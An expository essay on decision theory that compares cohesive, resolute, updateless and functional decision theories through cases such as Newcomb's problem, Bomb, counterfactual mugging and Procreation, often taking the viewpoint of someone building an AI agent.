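Meacham shows that a rule can avoid these disasters by constructing one. A comprehensive strategy, or CS, is a policy for everything an agent might ever face, pairing each possible decision problem with one of the acts available in it. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

The terms are:

- wᵢ is a complete way the world might be, and the sum runs over all of them.
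- ic stands for the agent's initial credences, the probabilities she started with.
- ic(wᵢ : CS) is the initial probability of wᵢ on the supposition that she acts in accordance with CS.
- iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially assigned to wᵢ.

The colon can stand for either evidential or causal supposition, so there are two versions of the theory. In both, the agent should perform the act that a strategy with the highest score picks out. She would have bound herself to this act if she could have, but she needs no willpower or earlier plan to perform it.

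As under UDT, the agent's evidence can affect what she does but not how she scores the strategies. Meacham defines a decision problem as including her current credences, so her evidence determines which entry in the strategy applies to her.

In Satan's Apple no strategy has the highest score, so Meacham accepts any strategy that scores close enough to the upper limit of 1. If "close enough" meant within a thousandth, Eve could stop after ten pieces, which are worth 1 − 1/1024. But she could also take the eleventh, and then the twelfth, because other acceptable strategies include them. The theory therefore permits the steps that lead out of Eden but never requires them. Theories that rely on actual plans can forbid those steps if Eve has already planned where to stop.

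Readers often ask why someone should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences and not by her current ones. Meacham finds this complaint hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility act by act, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means whatever the cohesive theory prescribes, someone who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. But this reply doesn't give her a reason to care about her initial credences. Meacham thinks we should believe the theory to the extent that its verdicts match our intuitions, so his case doesn't depend on the bridge premise.

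He says that rejecting the Binding Principle makes cohesive theories "more attractive by comparison", but that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible. Cohesive theories have odd consequences of their own. For example, suppose an alcoholic likes her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Going and staying sober is the highest-scoring strategy, so cohesive theories imply that she should go.

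A builder would disagree with the cohesive theory, which scores strategies as if the agent will carry them out. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking −20, and that the agent will drink with probability 0.7 if it goes to the bar. The cohesive theory favors going and staying sober, which is worth 10. But the builder has to consider what her agent will do once it is there. Going has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, which is less than 6, so she builds an agent that stays at home.

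### Plans an agent has really made

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, the earlier standpoint is one the agent actually occupied. A resolute chooser works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution intentionally. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor in time, after which the agent judges her acts by how good the plan looked when she adopted it. If she hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction is made, she resolves to take one box and later does so.

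But people in Newcomb's problem usually learn of the prediction only when they see the boxes. A resolute chooser has made no resolution by then, so she takes both boxes, like a follower of CDT. Greene credits Chrisoula Andreou with the general point that rules requiring an actual commitment sometimes do worse than rules based on what one would have committed to. A builder who expects her agent to face unannounced predictions would therefore choose a cohesive design over a resolute one.

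Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, though he had defended two-boxing for decades. He starts with a version of the toxin puzzle in which a scanner reads the agent's intention and the prize is $10,000. An ordinary causal diagram has a node for the act of drinking but none for the decision to drink, which may come much earlier. Spohn adds a node for the decision, with arrows to both the scanner's reading and the act. Deciding to drink therefore causes the agent to win the prize and to be ill for a few hours, so under CDT she should decide to drink.

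Spohn draws the same diagram for Newcomb's problem, with the prediction in place of the scanner's reading. The agent's decision causes both the prediction that she will take one box and her taking it. No arrow runs backwards in time. Ellery Eells had earlier explained the predictor's success by an unknown factor that causes both the prediction and the decision, and in his diagram two-boxing is still better. Spohn's only change is to make the decision itself the common cause.

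His view therefore differs from EDT. He would let Susan smoke, because the condition that causes her cancer would be there whatever she decided. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, independently of smoking, he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire and wouldn't smoke.

Spohn needs the decision to come before the prediction, but someone who first learns of the problem in front of the boxes seems to decide only then. He answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this when she deliberates, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

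It is weak because not everyone has such a commitment. If someone looks for one and finds that she is undecided, Spohn's diagram doesn't describe her, and nothing she decides now can affect the prediction. Spohn also says nobody knows the general rule for when to settle several later acts at once and when to leave them open.

Schwarz doubts that people who have bound themselves choose at all. On this view, someone who binds herself to one-boxing turns her later self into something like an automaton, who carries out the plan without weighing her information and goals. A rational agent may end up taking one box, though she can't rationally decide to take it. A defender of CDT can accept all this, because the only decision is the earlier one to bind herself, which CDT supports.

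According to Schwarz, Spohn recommends that we all bind ourselves in this way in advance. Spohn does say that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, and that the agent then drinks the toxin without further thought. So he too has the agent make the rational choice before the reward and merely carry it out later.

Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind herself. He attributes this idea to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they say only that rational people should welcome the ability, not that they must have it.

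He also describes how someone might move from binding to theories like cohesive decision theory and FDT. An agent could deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose, instead of executing a plan blindly. His point about automata doesn't apply to her, because she makes a decision in front of the boxes. But her decision isn't necessarily rational just because binding would have been.

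### Which earlier standpoint counts

A theory that relies on hypothetical plans has to specify who makes them and what the planner knows. The obvious reading of "initial credences" is the first ones the agent ever had. Meacham finds this arbitrary, since it is unclear why an agent's first credences should have more authority than its last. The first credences may also reflect the observation that the theory was meant to set aside, as when an agent is first switched on in front of two full transparent boxes and so has never been unsure what was in them.

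Meacham prefers to use the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether these "ur-priors" are the same for everyone. Meacham also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion to use the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation.

Removing all her evidence means removing her knowledge of the date, which causes the difficulty that Greene raised about a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. Under the causal version of the cohesive theory, the verdict depends on q, the sum of her chances of being located at each moment before then. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is ahead by

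q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Her evidence-free credences might be spread evenly over a million possible days. If 500 of them fall before the prediction, q is 0.0005, and the expected value of one-boxing is $500 less than that of two-boxing. If 10,000 do, q is 0.01, and one-boxing is worth $9,000 more. The same boxes and predictor can therefore lead to opposite advice, depending on where the prediction falls in a range of days that nobody has any evidence for choosing. The advice also depends on the prize in box B. If it were only $10,000, q would have to be above 10% for one-boxing to be better.

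Meacham offers a second formula for an agent who is unsure what her initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(icᵢ) × [Σ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)]

Here cr(icᵢ) is her current credence that her initial credences were icᵢ, and u(wⱼ) is her current utility for the world wⱼ. If she is 60% confident that q was 0.0005 and 40% confident that it was 0.01, one-boxing is ahead by 0.6 × (−$500) + 0.4 × $9,000 = $3,300. This averaging helps if she is unsure which probability is right, but not if no particular probability is right, as Greene suspects.

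The evidential version avoids the problem, because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence that the predictor expected it, whatever the date. But under that version Susan should give up smoking, because a strategy of not smoking is evidence that she lacks the harmful condition. Greene wants a theory on which Susan should smoke and the agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box, but neither version clearly implies both.

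The moment of coding is another possible standpoint, and a builder usually knows what day it is. Suppose she finishes the code in March 2017, the predictor examines it at noon on 1 July 2017, and the agent first runs in March 2018, with a working calendar. If we reason causally throughout, the standpoints compare as follows:

| Standpoint | Chance that the prediction is still to come | Strategy favoured |
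|---|---|---|
| The agent at the boxes | 0 | two-boxing |
| The agent's first credences | 0 | two-boxing |
| The agent's earliest possible resolution | 0 | two-boxing |
| Credences without evidence | unclear | one-boxing if above about 0.001 |
| The builder as she finishes the code | 1 | one-boxing |

Only the builder's standpoint clearly favours one-boxing. But the right choice from that standpoint depends on when the builder happened to finish the agent, and she may know things the agent never will. People are never coded, so a theory of rational choice for people would need a different standpoint or an imaginary builder.

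In his 2013 dissertation, Greene proposed "inceptive maximization", under which an agent judges plans from the beginning instead of from the present. He wanted to complete the project Gauthier had started. A theory of this kind also needs a definition of the beginning. Greene's later work suggests that it is the first moment at which an agent could adopt a decision theory. For the agent in the table, when that moment comes depends on whether having its code written counts as adopting one.

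### Whose goals count

Meacham's two formulas also differ in that the first uses the agent's original utilities and the second uses her present ones. If she used to care only about other people's happiness and now cares only about money, she may have to give her money away under the first formula, but she can keep it under the second.

Her values have changed in that case. Copying can create the same conflict even though, in a sense, everyone goes on wanting the same thing. An agent who likes ice cream and cares only about herself is about to step into a copying machine. Afterwards a coin toss will select one of the two copies, who can either eat one scoop herself or let the other copy have two. Before copying, the agent can expect to become either copy, or she may care equally about both. She works out the average for each copy:

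- if the selected copy takes the scoop: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 scoops
- if the selected copy gives it up: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 scoop

So she wants both copies to be disposed to give it up. But once the coin has landed, the selected copy, whichever one it is, gets one scoop by taking it and nothing by giving it up, so she has a selfish reason to abandon the disposition.

Only one copy chooses here, and the copy who benefits does nothing in return, whereas the two AI systems could each send the other $1,000,000.

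The coin makes the case look like an ordinary gamble that one copy has lost, and an updateless copy could still give up the scoop because she might have been the one to receive two. But suppose everyone knew from the start that the copy in the left-hand room would choose. The original agent still prefers two scoops for one of her successors to one scoop for the other. The left-hand copy has learned only which person she is, not anything new about how the world would turn out. She gives up the scoop if she uses the original agent's utilities, as in the first formula, but takes it if she uses her own, as in the second, because any plan that gives the scoop away leaves her with no ice cream.

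The builder's argument depends on the assumption that the builder wants what the agent wants. Here the original agent is in the builder's position, and the assumption is false after the copying. In the original Newcomb's problem, someone can tell a one-boxer that her policy will probably make her richer. Nobody can honestly tell the left-hand copy anything similar, so it is harder to believe that the original agent's preference makes the copy's sacrifice rational.

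Shared goals don't cause this problem. Meacham sketches a global version of his theory, in which an agent ranks strategies that cover every possible agent and then plays her own part in the best one. Eve's advisors all care about Eve, so they could use it to coordinate if they settled on the same strategy, such as one in which only the first hundred recommend taking their pieces. Selfish agents would often rank the strategies differently, each preferring one in which the others make the sacrifices.

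Wei Dai, who introduced UDT, thinks one reason many people find its advice bizarre is that their values are self-centred. UDT's utility function assigns values to whole ways the world might go, with no special place for "what happens to me". If the two copies share such a function, they agree about which of them should eat, but only because neither cares which one she is. Dai says he built this assumption into UDT without entirely intending to, and that it is unclear how to remove it while keeping the theory's good properties.

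He considers cohesive decision theory close to what he would call updateless EDT or updateless CDT. Unlike UDT, it does not treat the agent as a computation that may be running in several places. He is unsure whether self-centred values are philosophically justified. For AI systems he thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable, and a builder can leave them out by giving both copies the goal of maximizing how much ice cream gets eaten, no matter who eats it. People do seem to have self-centred values, so a theory that assumes them away may give the builder bad advice even if it advises her agents well.

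## Following a policy when it is known to cost you

The left-hand copy who gives up her ice cream knows what she is losing and that she will get nothing for it. A policy-level theory may require an agent to give up much more than ice cream. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which a follower of FDT knowingly burns to death when she could have lived by paying $100.

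### Bomb

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it, she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected the agent to take Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

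Followers of CDT and EDT take Right and pay the $100. A follower of FDT takes Left, reasoning that if her decision function returned "Left" for what she now sees, it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so the box would have been empty and she would have kept her $100. MacAskill finds taking Left much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

A builder who finishes before the prediction sees things differently. Let L be the value of the agent's life in dollars, and suppose that the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, just as the real one does. The expected losses are:

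- an agent that takes Left on seeing a bomb: L × 10⁻²⁴
- an agent that takes Right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

The first agent nearly always finds Left empty, and the second nearly always finds a bomb there. Taking Left is the better policy unless L is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion years of current world economic output. If L is $10 million, the first agent's expected loss is $10⁻¹⁷.

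### What the simulated agent sees

It is natural to suggest an agent that takes Left unless there is a bomb in it. Whether this helps depends on what the predictor showed the simulated agent, which MacAskill's story leaves open:

| Policy | Expected loss if the simulated agent sees a bomb | Expected loss if the simulated agent sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Left, whatever is in it | L × 10⁻²⁴ | L × 10⁻²⁴ |
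| Left, unless there is a bomb | about $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Right, whatever is in Left | $100 | $100 |

The suggestion works if the simulated agent sees an empty box, because the predictor watches it take Left and puts no bomb there. If the real agent finds a bomb anyway, the predictor has made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion predictions, and the agent takes Right. A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that UDT gives the same advice in this version, so the two sides have nothing to disagree about.

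If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the suggestion fails. The predictor watches it take Right, so she puts a bomb in Left, and the real agent pays $100. What it would have done with an empty box hardly ever matters. Bomb is a problem for policy-level theories only in this version. (The simulated agent then has to read a note about a prediction that nobody has made yet, which is odd but not impossible.)

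The predictor might instead try to predict what the agent will actually do given what she prepares. For an agent that takes Left unless there is a bomb, either prediction would come true. If she predicts Right, she plants a bomb and the agent takes Right, and if she predicts Left, she plants nothing and the agent takes Left. Suppose she would plant the bomb with probability b. The agent's expected loss is then b × $100, so taking Left regardless is still better if L is less than b × $10²⁶. Even if b were one in a million, this threshold would be $10²⁰.

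Some defenders of FDT give a different reason for taking Left: the agent may be the simulation. Someone who would take Left sees a bomb whenever the predictor simulates her, but in reality only once in a trillion trillion times, so if she sees one she is almost certainly simulated. The commenter who had asked what the simulation sees replied that this need not persuade a selfish agent. She will vanish after choosing if she is simulated, whatever she chooses, but Left will kill her if she is real. UDT cannot accommodate an agent who is selfish in this way. Another reader objected that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but did not know how to answer her if she said that she had not in fact bound herself.

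### Two demands that no theory can meet together

MacAskill uses Bomb to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Someone might object that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of anything in her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

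In an online exchange about AI safety and decision theory, a critic of UDT defended "Don't Make Things Worse", a principle similar to Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision is not rational if it would definitely make things worse. If "make" means "cause", the principle covers more cases than Guaranteed Payoffs does. For example, someone facing the original Newcomb's problem does not know what is in box B, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, but taking only box B is still certain to leave her $1,000 poorer than taking both boxes would.

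Policy-level theorists instead start by requiring that a theory not lead its followers to carry out a policy they would have paid to avoid if they had considered it before the prediction. This is Meacham's idea of a self-recommending theory, applied to the time before the prediction.

In Bomb, the two demands conflict. Guaranteed Payoffs requires the agent to take Right when she sees the bomb, and an agent who will do this can expect to lose $100. Before the prediction, anyone who ranks policies by expected value and values her life at less than $10²⁶ would rather be someone who takes Left, and would pay almost $100 to become such a person. Treating death as infinitely bad would avoid the conflict, but the conflict would return if a large fine replaced the bomb.

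| Theory | Choice on seeing the bomb | Meets Guaranteed Payoffs | Endorses this policy before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Right | yes | no |
| EDT | Right | yes | no |
| Son of CDT, adopted before the prediction | Left | no | yes |
| UDT and FDT | Left | no | yes |

Gauthier's revised test meets neither demand consistently. A rescued hitchhiker who applies it pays the driver, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Someone who applies it in Bomb takes Right, because keeping a commitment to Left would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. But before the prediction, she would have wanted to be someone who takes Left.

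If the prediction came before the agent was born, as in Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT never has cause to regret her theory. Only a builder who worked before the prediction could have wanted her to be different.

Supporters of UDT cite the third row of the table. Part of CDT's appeal is that its followers never knowingly make things worse. But followers who can rewrite themselves before the prediction will become agents who knowingly make things worse. UDT's supporters ask why anyone should keep CDT once it has lost this advantage.

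The critic in the exchange replied that the principle is about acts, not about what kind of person to become. In his version of the case, Omega puts $1 million in a transparent box if he predicts the agent will open it, and a bomb if he predicts she won't. Omega's predictions are wrong about once in a trillion. The critic thinks it would be rational for her to take a pill beforehand that makes her open the box no matter what. He also thinks it would be deeply irrational to open the box when she can see the bomb, and he finds nothing strange in holding both views.

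Another participant doubted that our intuitions are precise enough to support this. "A rational person would not make things worse" sounds about as obvious as "it is not rational to make things worse", but the first is a claim about people and counts against becoming the kind of person the pill produces. The critic's intuition supports CDT only if it is about acts alone. The critic says it is, and his opponents can do little to show otherwise.

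### The odds, and the one unlucky agent

Demski replies to MacAskill that the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left will do better than one who takes Right. On this view, someone who complains about the remaining case is like a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds, loses, and then calls it a bad bet. Another commenter compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

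Unlike the gambler, who can't take back her bet, and the passengers, who can't get off the plane, the agent in Bomb can still take Right. She is more like someone at the gate who has just learned that this plane will crash. Demski could answer that an agent who would turn back at the gate never had such good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true, but it is only a reason to be someone who boards, and the critics already accept that reason.

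Demski goes further and says that nobody should pose a decision problem without having in mind a definite way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction and wants to judge agents by how well they deal with it as a whole. In Bomb the construction includes the prediction, so an agent who takes Left does very well. If MacAskill had left out the predictor and said only that Left kills and Right costs $100, a follower of UDT would take Right like everyone else. Demski makes the same point with game theory, which commonly requires a strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards. UDT requires only that it be the best from the start.

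Critics answer that the agent is no longer choosing in advance. Schwarz imagines someone who would be ruined if her indiscretion became public, and who can keep it secret with a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and she will never face a similar situation again. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

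Schwarz's readers answered him with an argument from LessWrong that the person facing the threat might be hypothetical, someone the blackmailer is only thinking about. If she refuses to pay, she probably is hypothetical, and the blackmailer never contacts the real person. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thinks anyone would be insane not to pay the $1, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

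Supporters of FDT say that Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral either, because the dispute is about whether a choice should be judged only by the payoffs that are still available. One commenter said the principle does little more than judge FDT by CDT. This is an exaggeration, since followers of EDT also accept the principle in Bomb, although they disagree with CDT about the original Newcomb's problem. The principle is also plausible to people who have never heard of either theory. Still, a principle that assumes only the remaining payoffs matter will not persuade someone who doubts that assumption.

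### Paying after the coin has landed

An agent who takes Left might say that she will almost certainly never see a bomb. She can't say anything similar about counterfactual mugging, where half of the people who would pay Omega have to do so. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 for certain and brings nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it, even though paying was the better policy before the toss. If the rarity of bombs is her only reason for taking Left, then to justify paying Omega she needs the more controversial claim that she should still judge her choice as she would have before the toss.

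A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to make paying seem more ordinary with an example. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin that wins her $2 or loses her $1. If she loses, she can back out. If she wins, the predictor pays only if he thinks she would have paid after losing. The bet will not affect the rest of her life. For someone who pays her losses, it is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. For someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs, it is worth nothing, because the predictor knows she would back out after losing and so won't pay her if she wins. The commenter complains that the principle prevents her from cooperating with herself across the two ways the coin might land.

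This describes well what she loses, but an agent who has lost the toss might not see the winner as someone to cooperate with, since nobody won. In the online exchange, a supporter of UDT suggested that she cares about what happens on both heads and tails before the toss, but only about tails once she learns the result. Schmied similarly describes the reason for paying as something like cooperating with one's past self. On either account, the agent who refuses has stopped giving weight to something that used to matter to her, which is not a miscalculation, and it is hard to show that she must keep giving it weight.

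Carlsmith has a version that makes paying harder to defend. Omega does not yet know whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. If it is odd, she will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, she will give the agent $1 million, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid had it been odd. To someone who thinks odd and even equally likely, paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

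and refusing is worth nothing. The digit turns out to be odd. If this had been a coin, the agent could at least think that it might have landed the other way. But a digit of pi could not have been different, so if she pays, she does so for the sake of something that was never possible. Carlsmith allows that she might find some comfort in asking how Omega picked the digit, since Omega could have picked another one.

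### Procreation

Schwarz applies the same test to a case in which no builder would want the agent to do what FDT recommends. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that his father would have had none and the man would not exist. He would rather live miserably than not exist. Schwarz concludes that, under FDT, the man should have children.

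Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life 2, and not existing 0. Let s be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. Then the values under FDT are:

- having children: 2
- not having children: (1 − s) × 10

A follower of FDT therefore has children if s is above 0.8, even though he knows that he exists and that his life would be better without them. This choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs. A follower of CDT compares 10 for a childless life with 2 for a life with children, and stays childless.

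In Bomb, someone who violates the principle is at least following a policy that her builder had good reason to choose, but that is not true here. A builder who could shape only how the son chooses would have no effect on the father, so she would want the son to remain childless. Schwarz argues that a follower of FDT considers what would happen if FDT gave different advice to everyone who follows it, not just the results of her own disposition. A builder would favour having children only if she chose a theory for the father and son together and cared enough about the son's existence. If she cared only about the father, she would want him to stay childless too.

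A reader objected that the story is incoherent. If each man exists only because his father made the same choice for the same reason, then the grandfather must have been in this position too, and so on without end. Any first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children, so the family would never have started. The objection holds against a version in which father and son are certain to choose alike. Schwarz replied that he never meant the correlation to be perfect. He added that he can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT followers do better in Procreation, though he accepts that selfish FDT followers often do better in cases like blackmail.

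### How far the intuitions carry

Some of the horror of Bomb may come from its numbers. A commenter on MacAskill's essay imagines a button that pays $100 to whoever presses it but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press it, although they take far greater risks every day for much less. The commenter would prefer a version that replaces the bomb with a $1,000 fine and has a higher error rate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, an agent that always takes Left loses 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 on average. One that takes Right whenever it sees the fine loses 0.99 × $100 = $99 on average.

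In this version, one in a hundred agents who follow the better policy knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. She still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but her choice looks more stubborn than mad. This suggests that people react to Bomb at least partly because the agent burns to death.

Carlsmith finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive in the abstract but doesn't think it decisive, because his intuitions change from case to case. He would be happy to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. To rule out the influence of gratitude, he replaces the driver with a mean machine that isn't conscious. It demands only that he burn the money in the street, and it destroys itself before he reaches a cash machine. While in the desert, he would, if he could, strap a bomb to his arm, set to go off unless he paid. He then asks why he should need the bomb when he could simply learn to keep his commitments.

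He feels more conflicted about a case in which aliens want to enslave humanity, but will invade only if they predict that the agent won't respond by pressing a button that destroys the world. They have just invaded, and slavery would be better than death. Pressing the button, like paying the driver, might be what the best policy requires, but far fewer people would be happy to do it.

Carlsmith also argues that anyone who takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem is closer to violating Guaranteed Payoffs than she may think. Suppose the predictor was her great-grandfather, who left the two boxes in the attic. She carries the opaque box downstairs and opens it. The other box is still in the attic with $1,000 inside, and she can go back for it. She now knows what she has and what she would gain by going back, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to go. But if she is someone who would go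 back, her great-grandfather probably foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. Unless something prevents her from returning, she can't both follow the principle and expect to find $1 million in the opaque box.

This makes it harder to defend taking only the opaque box while refusing to give up money for certain. Carlsmith is nevertheless uneasy about following the best policy in every case. A rule against knowingly destroying value excludes many foolish acts, and an agent who abandons it has to rely on having worked out the best policy correctly. That policy might require a traveller to pay the driver, or it might require her to refuse even a free ride and die in the desert, so as to discourage her younger self from going there.
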